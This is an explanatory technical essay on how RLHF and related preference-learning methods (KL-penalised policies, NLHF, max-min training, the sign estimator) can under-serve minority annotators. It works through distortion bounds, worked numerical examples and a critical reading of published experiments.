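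Chakraborty and colleagues note that learning a separate reward for each group wouldn't be enough, because they still want a single model at the end. They justify the max-min objective by the egalitarian principle from social choice theory that society should raise the lowest utility. Someone who rejects that principle can accept the theorem and still keep the pooled reward model.

### How optimisation enlarges a majority

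If 80% of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, the pooled reward gap is ln 4, as in the admissions example. The policy stage multiplies the starting odds of y₁ over y₂ by 4^(1/β). The table shows the trained policy's probability of producing the majority's response, y₁, relative to y₂.

| KL coefficient β | Starting model at 50–50 | Starting model at 5–95 against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
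| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.99998 |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either response and β is 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' split. At 0.1, the minority's response practically disappears. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range for β as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the policy gives the response preferred by even a 51% majority about 98% of the time. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

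In the last column, the starting model strongly favours the response that most annotators dislike. A large β preserves that preference, so the 80% majority gets its preferred response only 17% of the time. Raising β therefore isn't a general fix for the neglect of minorities, because it moves the policy towards the starting model's preferences, which may be nothing like the proportions in the population.

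These figures describe the exact optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it, though in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour experiments PPO did drive a small model to give one answer almost every time. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Xiao and colleagues add that a reward model often overfits its data, in which case β may partly correct the scale of its scores. One therefore can't infer from a published β alone how far a deployed model has overweighted the majority.

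### Preference collapse

Chakraborty and colleagues blame the single reward. Xiao and colleagues argue that the policy stage would be biased even if the reward model described people's choices perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace this to the starting model. If the starting model gives one of two responses almost no chance, the KL penalty can keep that probability near zero whatever people prefer. They also show that replacing KL with other divergences from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias.

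They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B to see how common such lopsided starting points are. The starting model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predicted preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If each piece has a probability of one half, an answer with 20 extra pieces is about a million times less likely. This weakens the link to minority views, because a model can express the same opinion in many wordings, and the probability of one exact text is a poor guide to how often the model expresses that opinion.

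Their remedy replaces the KL penalty. Suppose that a prompt has several possible responses with rewards r_i, and that the policy gives them probabilities π_i. Developers maximise

Σ π_i · ( r_i + R(π_i) ),

and the problem is to find a function R for which the best probabilities are proportional to e^(r_i). At the maximum, r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every response. Proportionality to e^(r_i) means that r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives

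R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant,

and the solution is −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The preference-matching objective is therefore average reward plus entropy, with no starting model in it. A reward gap of ln 4 now produces an 80–20 split whatever model the developers start from.

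The new objective worked badly on real text. OPT-1.3B trained with it had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value that high indicates gibberish. Llama 2 7B did better, but one of its sample outputs was just the word "thank" repeated. The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading probability across all possible strings of word pieces, and almost all of those strings are meaningless.

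Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the entropy term to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model and keep a KL penalty for the rest. They tested this conditional version on the HH-RLHF data, using 40% of it to train the reward model and another 40% for the policy stage. They measured the divergence between the policy's relative preference for two sampled responses and the reward model's. At the most favourable settings, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%). With β at 0.1, the improvement for Llama was only 13%.

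The experiment tested agreement with a reward model and included no groups of people. The method is meant to preserve minority answers, but the policy became less diverse by the researchers' own measure. In the Llama run with the 29% improvement, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 word pieces. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure how any group fared, though a later survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), credits them with showing that preference collapse disproportionately affects underrepresented groups.

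Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as a common way to preserve the original model's diversity, but also cites a study that found a limited range of political views in models trained with the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes the collapse and that the penalty works against it. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's probability, so that the policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their reward.

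The table above helps reconcile much of this. Without a penalty, the policy would always give the highest-reward response, even if only 51% of people preferred it. Reward maximisation therefore favours the majority, and a small β does little to change that. The penalty causes the other distortion, a pull towards responses the starting model was already likely to give.

### Is matching the population the right goal?

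Suppose 80% of users want y₁, 20% want y₂, and everyone cares equally. A policy that always gives y₁ satisfies 80% of users. A policy that matches the population gives every user y₁ with probability 80% and y₂ with probability 20%, so members of the majority get what they want 80% of the time and members of the minority 20% of the time. Overall, users get their preferred response 68% of the time, so matching helps the minority but lowers average satisfaction.

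Matching the proportion of people who give each answer makes more sense when the range of answers matters in itself. Slocum and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. A model that picks the minimum wage 99% of the time would misrepresent public opinion to the many people who consult it. If a question has a correct answer, though, a model that matched the proportions would repeat popular mistakes as often as people make them. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only where the answer depends on personal opinion or preference.

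Preference matching also reproduces the reward model's distribution, which may differ from the population's when there are three or more responses. In the earlier example, 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A preference-matching policy based on the pooled fit would give B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, yet 60% of people would choose A and nobody would choose C. Because everyone prefers B to C, the policy would give an answer that everyone considers worse than B about one time in nine.

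A model that matches the annotators' split exactly also reproduces the mistakes of those who clicked carelessly. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms, one that rewards entropy, with weight α, and one that keeps the policy close to the starting model, with weight β. Setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 would give the majority's response a probability of about 0.75 in the 5–95 example, close to its 80% support. But when they trained Mistral 7B models this way, settings between standard training and full proportionality worked best, since quality fell as the entropy weight rose. They suggest that noisy labels may be one reason. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and researchers think much of this is random error, so giving the majority extra weight may remove some of it.

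Researchers have also studied whether other training methods can achieve proportionality. Game-theoretic alignment drops the single reward and trains a policy to produce responses that people prefer to those of a competing policy. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no method of this type can match preferences exactly if its payoff is a smooth function of the preference probabilities.

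*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes proportionality to the population of annotators a formal requirement. Several mixtures of opinion can produce the same pairwise data, so the method estimates the range of populations that fit the data. It then builds a policy that also respects unanimous preferences and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. An adjustable setting trades proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head comparison. In the example with 60 and 40 people, exact proportionality would mean giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, while choosing the Condorcet winner would mean always giving A.

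## What theory proves about losses in average utility

A model that neglects a minority could serve people well on average if the majority gains more than the minority loses. Pooled comparisons can't show whether this happens, because they record how often people choose each response, and that rate barely changes as an already strong preference gets stronger.

### How the logistic curve flattens strong preferences

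In the college-admissions example, general advice (A) is worth 0.1 to 80% of users, and grant information (B) is worth 1 to the other 20%. The average utility is 0.08 for A and 0.20 for B, so B is worth 2.5 times as much on average. We assume people choose noisily, with choice sharpness η.

| η | The 80% pick A | The 20% pick A | A wins overall | Pooled reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 26.9% | 47.4% | B |
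| 5 | 62.2% | 0.7% | 49.9% | B |
| 10 | 73.1% | 0.005% | 58.5% | A |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0% | 79.5% | A |

The pooled reward ranks the two responses correctly at η = 1 but wrongly at η = 10, and the switch comes just above η = 5. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority in every row. But as η rises from 1 to 10, the minority's rate of choosing B goes from 73% to almost 100% and can barely rise further, while the majority's rate of choosing A keeps climbing. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero and flattens further out, so doubling a small utility gap nearly doubles the lead over 50%, while doubling a large gap adds almost nothing.

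Noise in people's choices therefore helps here, because it reveals something about how much they care, whereas perfectly consistent choices would reveal only which response they prefer.

Knowing η wouldn't solve the problem. If η is 5 and the majority's value for A rises from 0.1 to 0.1007, A and B each win half of the comparisons, though B's average utility is still about 2.5 times A's. Swapping the labels gives a second population, in which 80% of people mildly prefer B and 20% strongly prefer A. Each response again wins half of the comparisons, but now A's average utility is about 2.5 times B's. Comparisons from unidentified people can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected. A policy that gives each response half the time gets an average utility of 0.14 in either population, while always giving the better response would get 0.20.

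Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every choice curve that isn't a straight line.

### How much any method can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculate what this ignorance can cost. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1 as before, they take one prompt and give every user the same η. The distortion of a method is then

the largest value, over all populations, of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility under the method's policy),

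as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. The benchmark in the numerator is a single policy chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities. If the method has to stay within some KL divergence of the starting model, so does the benchmark.

Their central theorem covers the case where each user supplies one comparison. No method of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

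This is about 1.08 at η = 1 and 2.53 at η = 5, and for large η it is close to η/2.

The proof extends the coin-flip example to many responses. A small minority, with share q, values one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount ε. People are indifferent among the ordinary responses, so those split their comparisons evenly. The special response also wins exactly half of its comparisons if

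q · ( σ(η) − ½ ) = (1 − q) · ( σ(ηε) − ½ ).

For small ε, the last bracket is about ηε/4. The special response has an average utility of q and the others have (1 − q)ε, so their ratio is (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½), which simplifies to D(η). At η = 5 and ε = 0.01, for example, the votes balance when the minority is 2.5%. The special response then has an average utility of 0.0247, and each other response has 0.0098. Since the votes split evenly on every pair, a method can only guess which response is special, and with enough responses it nearly always guesses wrong.

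### What the pooled reward can lose

Without a limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF puts all probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in this case is at most D(η)². With three or more responses, the distortion is always greater than D(η), and for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

| η | Unavoidable with one comparison per user | Upper limit for the pooled reward, no KL limit |
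|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These limits are mild by the standards of voting theory. When voters choose without error, Borda's distortion is infinite.

The result also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The leaderboard ranks them with the same Bradley-Terry fit, so the top model could be much less useful to the average user than another model. Gölz and colleagues also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the choice of pairs affects the fit.

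### The loss can explode under a KL limit

In practice, RLHF keeps the policy close to its starting model, which can make the worst case exponentially worse as η grows. Gölz and colleagues' construction has three responses, as in the following version with η = 5.

| | 97% of users | 3% of users | Average utility | Share of candidates in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.5% |
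| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 99% |

Nearly every comparison involving a or b is against c, so the fitted rewards of a and b depend mostly on how often each beats c. Response b beats c 3.6% of the time, because a few people strongly prefer it, while a beats c only 3.2% of the time. The pooled reward therefore ranks b above a, even though people who compare the two directly prefer a to b 71% of the time.

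With no KL limit, the mistake would be harmless because the policy would choose c. But suppose the starting model almost never produces c and splits its probability evenly between a and b. A KL limit of log 2 is just large enough for the policy to move all its probability onto b. Average utility is then about 0.03 instead of 0.194, which is lower by a factor of 6.5. In the same setup with η = 10, three users in 10,000 are enough to put b ahead, and the factor exceeds 300.

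The construction needs a severe mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to give. The mismatch will be smaller for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's outputs. When the two distributions are the same, Gölz and colleagues know only that RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least roughly η. If developers choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way rather than independently, the distortion has no upper limit at any η.

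### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a form of game-theoretic alignment. Two policies each produce a response, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other. The goal is to find a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. Because the game is symmetric, such a policy wins at least half the time against every rival.

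For a single prompt with no KL limit, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. In the earlier example with 60 and 40 people, it chooses A, whereas the pooled reward chose B. If the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, as with the three groups who ranked red, blue and green, the lottery chooses each response with probability one third. In practice, developers approximate the solution by training a policy against versions of itself.

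NLHF's distortion is exactly D(η), the lowest that one comparison per user permits, with or without a KL limit and however developers choose the pairs. The proof is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ( η(u − v) ) − ½ ≤ η · ( u/4 − s·v ), where s = ( σ(η) − ½ ) / η.

Here ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and s is its average slope between 0 and η. Averaging over users turns the left-hand side into a win rate minus one half, and turns u and v into average utilities. The NLHF policy's win rate against the policy with the highest average utility is at least one half, so for this pair the right-hand side can't be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4s) times NLHF's, and 1/(4s) equals D(η).

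The pooled reward lacks this guarantee because a Borda winner only has to do well against a typical candidate and may lose to the best response in a direct comparison. The proof for Borda has to use the typical candidate as an intermediate step and apply the inequality twice, which produces the square.

NLHF has the best worst case, but it isn't better in every case. In the three-response example, it would compare a with b directly and choose a. It wouldn't help the college adviser, though. At η = 10, A beats B in 58.5% of comparisons, so without a KL limit NLHF always gives general advice and loses the same factor of 2.5 as the pooled reward.

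Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies leave a maximal lottery unchanged, but copies that differ very slightly can change it.

### Worst cases and typical losses

These bounds don't estimate the loss from a real chatbot, but an example from Gölz and colleagues helps in judging their size. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6 and D(η) is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider a reasonable guarantee. With no limit on drift, the figure for the pooled reward at that η is between 2.34 and 5.5.

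The ratio also depends on where utility is zero, which can't be determined from comparisons. Suppose the adviser's majority values general advice at 0.6 and grant information at 0.5, instead of 0.1 and 0. The choice probabilities and the difference of 0.12 between the two averages stay the same. But the averages become 0.48 and 0.60, so choosing A loses a factor of only 1.25. The worst cases all involve people who get almost nothing from most of the responses, which seems unlikely when a competent model wrote them.

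*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a tighter bound for when people nearly agree. The bound depends on the difference between the average utility if all users got their own favourite response and the average utility of the best single policy. With enough data, NLHF's average utility is below the best single policy's by at most D(η) − 1 times this difference. If the two averages are 0.80 and 0.76 and η = 5, NLHF achieves at least 0.70, a distortion of at most 1.09, whereas the general bound is 2.53. If everyone shares a favourite that the KL limit allows, the loss disappears.

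They also measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to calculate utility. NLHF's distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28. A policy that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. The measured losses are much smaller than the worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is very different from open-ended conversation.

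To study the pooled reward, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how strongly respondents favoured each answer and calculated Borda scores. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136 (9%), but the ranking stayed the same on most questions. In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda score put the third of four options first, although each political group ranked it second or third. Average reward favoured the last option, "not at all likely". The estimated strengths of preference are uncertain because they come from a model fitted to how often people gave each answer.

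### The case for a single average reward

Shirali and colleagues give probably the best defence of using one reward. They argue that if developers must serve everyone with the same policy, the right target is the average of the user types' rewards. However, RLHF and DPO don't estimate that average.

Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, so it shouldn't change the result of a sensible rule for combining people's rewards either. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, any rule that meets this requirement and scores a response from each type of person's reward for it must be a weighted sum of those rewards plus a constant.

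Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which option a max-min objective selects, even though nobody's choices change. For example, one type of user might value A at 3 and B at 1, while another values A at 0 and B at 1. A has the higher average reward, 1.5 to 1, but max-min selects B because B's worst reward is 1 and A's is 0. If both of the second type's rewards increase by 5, A still has the higher average, 4 to 3.5, but max-min now selects A because the worst rewards are 3 for A and 1 for B.

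Defenders of max-min can reply that developers may fix the zero point another way, for example by measuring each group's reward relative to the starting model's answers. The groups' rewards then share a reference point and the test no longer applies, though someone would still have to justify that reference point. The theorem also allows unequal weights. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights as the natural default, but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

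If we accept average reward as the target, the remaining problem is statistical. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the ranking by average reward, which generalizes the coin-flip problem. Learning that ranking requires either more information about the annotators or an assumption about how they differ.

### A correction from two labels by the same person

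DPO treats the average of the types' choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of someone with the average reward. For a pair of responses with an average reward gap of d, a closer approximation is

average win rate ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where V is the variance of the reward gap across user types and σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. When d is positive the curvature is negative, so disagreement pulls the win rate back towards one half. Ignoring V makes the average preference look weaker than it is.

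Anonymous data can't reveal V, but having each person label the same pair twice can. If p is a person's chance of picking y₁, the overall win rate is E[p] and the average chance of picking y₁ both times is E[p²]. The variance of p is E[p²] − E[p]², and dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of V. For example, if y₁ wins 65% of the time overall, 42% of people pick it twice when everyone has the same 65% chance of picking it, compared with 65% when that share of people always pick it and the rest never do.

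Shirali and colleagues avoid having to ask annotators the same question twice by training a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same annotator, then using it to predict what would happen if a question were repeated. In a small artificial environment with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, whereas the policy with the best average reward favoured responses on either side of it. The corrected version of DPO shifted towards those responses, and exaggerating the correction shifted it further.

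The variance measures how much people disagree but not which side cares more. For the college adviser at η = 10, three average gaps satisfy the corrected formula, about −2.5, 0.6 and 1.9 (positive values favour A), but the true gap is −1.2. The correction is an approximation for modest disagreement and is unreliable when a few people care enormously.

### Learning only from unanimous panels

An exact method exists for richer data, in which one member of each user type labels every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all the labelers agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a type whose reward for y₁ exceeds its reward for y₂ by d picks y₁ with odds of e^d. The odds that a unanimous panel picked y₁ are the product of the types' odds, which is e raised to the sum of their reward gaps. That sum is the number of types times the average gap, so a suitably rescaled DPO loss on the unanimous pairs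 recovers the policy with the best average reward.

Relying on unanimous panels requires a lot of data. The adviser's users can be represented by a panel of five, with four members who mildly prefer A and one who badly needs B. At η = 10, unanimous panels correctly favour B by about 400 to 1. But only one panel in 190 is unanimous, because unanimity usually requires all four members of the majority to choose against their own preference by chance.

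Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, no loss can also use the other 189 panels and still reach the right answer, as long as the loss depends on the responses only through the policy and the starting model. Developers who want both must give up this direct kind of training. They can learn a separate reward for each type, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons with the average and then run DPO, but this requires training several reward models.

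The team tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The improvement is real, but the experiment overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers resampled the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. A real project can't resample human annotators' labels this way, so it would have to discard the pairs on which they disagree.

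### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the data anonymous and instead assumes that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, a majority prefers whichever of two responses has the higher average utility.

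To see why, write a person's utility gap as t + e, where t is the average gap and e is that person's deviation. If e is symmetric, then the average of σ(e) is exactly one half, because σ(e) and σ(−e) add up to 1. The average of σ(t + e) increases with t, so it exceeds one half exactly when t is positive. (The paper states the assumption for each response separately, but the proof needs it for the difference between two responses, which is a stronger condition.)

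The method therefore fits a reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring the size of the reward gaps. It replaces the logistic loss with one that counts the choices the reward gets wrong. That loss is hard to minimise exactly, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training. For rewards that are linear in a response's features, they prove that the error in the estimated direction shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

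Aouad and colleagues also explain why the usual loss goes wrong. When the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit is a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of that person's choices, so it is largest for people who are unsure. Under the same assumptions, a person's weight becomes inversely proportional to the strength of their preference as that preference gets stronger, so weight times strength levels off at a constant. Someone who cares a hundred times as much as a typical user therefore has limited influence, but not zero. Aouad and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that those who care most have no influence on the fit.

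The experiment used 200 "digital twins", language-model personas that other researchers had each built from roughly 500 survey answers by a real American. GPT-4o-mini played each persona and gave its probability of preferring one answer over another for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The team fitted a utility function to each persona and treated the average of these functions as the true average utility. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average utility was 63° under the standard loss and 41° under the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from about 12% to 8%. The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of it. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that sorted annotators into two, three or five groups, even though that algorithm used information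 about which labels came from the same annotator.

These people are simulated, and their preferences differed little. Across randomly chosen questions, two personas' probabilities differed by 10 percentage points on average. The college adviser's users are about as far from symmetric as possible, because the majority has a mild preference and the minority has a very strong one. In that example, the sign estimator at η = 10 picks the majority's preferred response, which is the wrong one, as do the pooled reward and NLHF.

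### What richer feedback can identify

If rewards are linear, average utility can be recovered without assuming symmetry. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so when two responses are nearly identical, their win rate depends almost entirely on the average utility gap. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Fox and colleagues that choices of this kind can identify average utility. Suppose the adviser could blend A and B, with utilities changing in proportion, and showed people two blends whose shares of B differed by one percentage point. At η = 10, the blend closer to A would win 49.7% of the time, correctly indicating that B is better on average. But distinguishing 49.7% from 50% at two standard errors would take about 110,000 comparisons, and real answers can't be blended this neatly.

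Asking each person for more than one comparison is probably more practical. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues on rewards that are linear in known features. With only one comparison per annotator, developers can't tell whether people are generally indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of user types. Developers could then optimise average utility or any other measure of welfare, including one that gives priority to the worst off.

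The further conditions matter because two answers about the same pair may not show which side cares more. In the coin-flip populations with η at 5, asking everyone about the same pair twice would reveal that people disagree, because 62% would repeat their answer rather than 50%. But A and B would each win both times for 31% of people, whichever side cares more. A third answer would show the difference. If the minority strongly prefers B, then B wins all three times for 24% of people and A for 19%. The results for two comparisons avoid this problem by using many different pairs and assuming that the same features determine a person's preferences on all of them.

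Other kinds of feedback also carry more information than binary labels. An and Du read Chidambaram and colleagues' results as a reason to collect ternary feedback instead. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that asking for the best of three responses identifies nearly everything under suitable conditions. Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that an annotator with no preference must still pick a response when the choice is forced, so some apparent disagreement may be indifference.

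More data won't be enough unless developers also change how they use it. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with two or more comparisons per user, the lower bound D(η) still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. RLHF and NLHF are both such methods when no KL limit binds. In the hardest cases, the response with the highest average utility loses every such vote because only a small minority wants it. To choose it, a method would have to use each person's set of answers to work out how strongly that minority cares, and then overrule the majority.

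## Experiments with simulated majority and minority groups

Developers can't learn from worst-case bounds how much a minority loses in practice, so researchers have turned to experiments. Simulated groups are the easiest to study because researchers write each group's preferences themselves and can check what each group gets. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the tests that later papers build on, using GPT-2 and Tulu 2 7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Both are far behind current models. The pooled reward models in these tests favoured the larger group. The evidence for max-min training, the team's remedy, is weaker than it first appears.

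### How max-min training works

The max-min objective looks for the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of [ average of r_u under π − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) ],

where r_u is the reward function of group u. The size of a group doesn't appear in the formula. Take the earlier example, where groups of 70% and 30% differ by 2 points in opposite directions, and say that each group values its favourite response at 1 and the other at −1. Pooled training with β at 0.1 gives the larger group's answer almost every time. Max-min training leaves a model that starts at 50–50 where it is, because a move in either direction would hurt one of the groups.

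Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, so the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm infers the groups from the labels. It needs to know which comparisons came from the same annotator, but nothing else about that person. The steps are:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that annotator's choices most probable.
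3. Refit each group's reward model on the comparisons of its annotators, using the ordinary logistic loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Score the current policy with every group's reward model and find the group with the lowest result.
6. Use PPO to move the policy towards that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 5.

In step 2, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that each reward model gives to an annotator's choices, and assigns the annotator to the group whose model gives the higher product. Suppose an annotator made three choices. If the first model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and the second gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the products are 0.34 and 0.06, so the annotator joins the first group. Statisticians call alternating between assigning annotators and refitting the models expectation-maximisation. In the policy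 stage, the worst-off group can change after any update, so training may alternate between groups.

### Film reviews by GPT-2

In the smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and always preferred the review that a sentiment classifier rated more positive. The minority supplied the other 20% and always preferred the shorter review. Pooled training produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

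These two aims hardly conflict, because the majority cares little about length and the minority cares little about sentiment. A short, positive review therefore suits both groups.

The pooled comparisons should even favour a short positive review. If each group is indifferent to the other's criterion, such a review beats a long positive one in 60% of comparisons, a short negative one in 90%, and a long negative one every time. It therefore has the highest Borda score, and a reward model that fitted the pooled comparisons exactly would rank it first. But the 60% win rate for brevity corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.41, compared with about 2.2 for the 90% win rate for positive sentiment. Perhaps the reward model was too imprecise, or the policy training too short, for the smaller gap to matter.

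The experiment shows that pooled training can miss an answer that would please both groups. It doesn't test what max-min does when one group's gain is the other's loss.

### Users with opposite instructions

The Tulu experiment comes closer to a real conflict. GPT-4 played the annotators, following one of two instructions in each of three preference sets:

- In P1, group A wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and group B wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
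- In P2, group A wanted concise answers, and group B wanted very informative ones with all the background.
- In P3, group A wanted answers that were friendly and funny, and group B wanted unfriendly ones.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained single reward models on P1 with different ratios of group A to group B. The table shows how often the reward model matched each group's choices. The last column, which is not in the paper, weights the groups by their share of the training data.

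| Ratio of A to B | Majority (A) | Minority (B) | Total in the paper | Weighted by training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10:1, the reward model agrees with the minority less than half the time. Minority accuracy falls by 22 points between 1:1 and 2:1, and by only 7 more between 2:1 and 10:1. This is roughly what one would expect from a single model fitted to both groups' pooled data, since it follows even a narrow majority.

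The paper's total gives both groups equal weight, even when one is ten times the size of the other. This total falls from 0.686 at a 1:1 ratio to 0.568 at 10:1. If we weight each group by its share of the training data, accuracy is about 0.69 at both ratios. The drop therefore hurts the minority rather than the average user, at least if we ignore how much people care.

If both reward models served a population with ten A users for every B user, the one trained on balanced data would have an average accuracy of 0.671, compared with 0.689 for the one trained on skewed data. Balancing the data would therefore lower average accuracy by less than 2 points and raise the minority's accuracy by 28. All the accuracies for the two groups are multiples of 0.004, which suggests 250 test pairs per group and a standard error of about 3 points. Skewing the data raised the majority's accuracy by 5 points,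 which could easily be chance, but the minority's 28-point loss is too large to be chance.

### Win rates after policy training

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and compared their answers with those of the original Tulu model. GPT-4 judged the answers to 50 prompts according to each group's instruction. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Training | P1 A | P1 B | P2 A | P2 B | P3 A | P3 B |
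|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

In all three sets with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the majority preferred the RLHF-trained model to the original, but the minority preferred the original. Every group preferred the max-min model to the original. The majority also preferred it to the 10:1 RLHF model, so max-min training seems to have helped the minority without hurting the majority.

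That comparison is probably unfair. The paper's description suggests that the max-min policy was trained on users divided evenly between the groups, while the 10:1 model was trained on skewed data. If so, max-min should be compared with the single reward at 1:1. Max-min still scores higher for all six groups, but five of the six differences are 3 points or less. Group B scores about 15 points higher on P1 with max-min than with the 10:1 model, but a single reward trained on balanced data already provides 7 of those points. On P2 and P3, balancing the data provides 70% to 80% of the gain. Much of the apparent benefit of max-min may therefore come from having equal amounts of data from each group.

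The differences are also small for a sample of 50 prompts. If the judge compares each pair of answers once, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so even the 15-point difference on P1 is not conclusive by itself. The pattern across sets is more convincing than any single figure, because the minority's win rate is below the majority's in all nine skewed comparisons. However, these comparisons share prompts and a judge, so they aren't independent.

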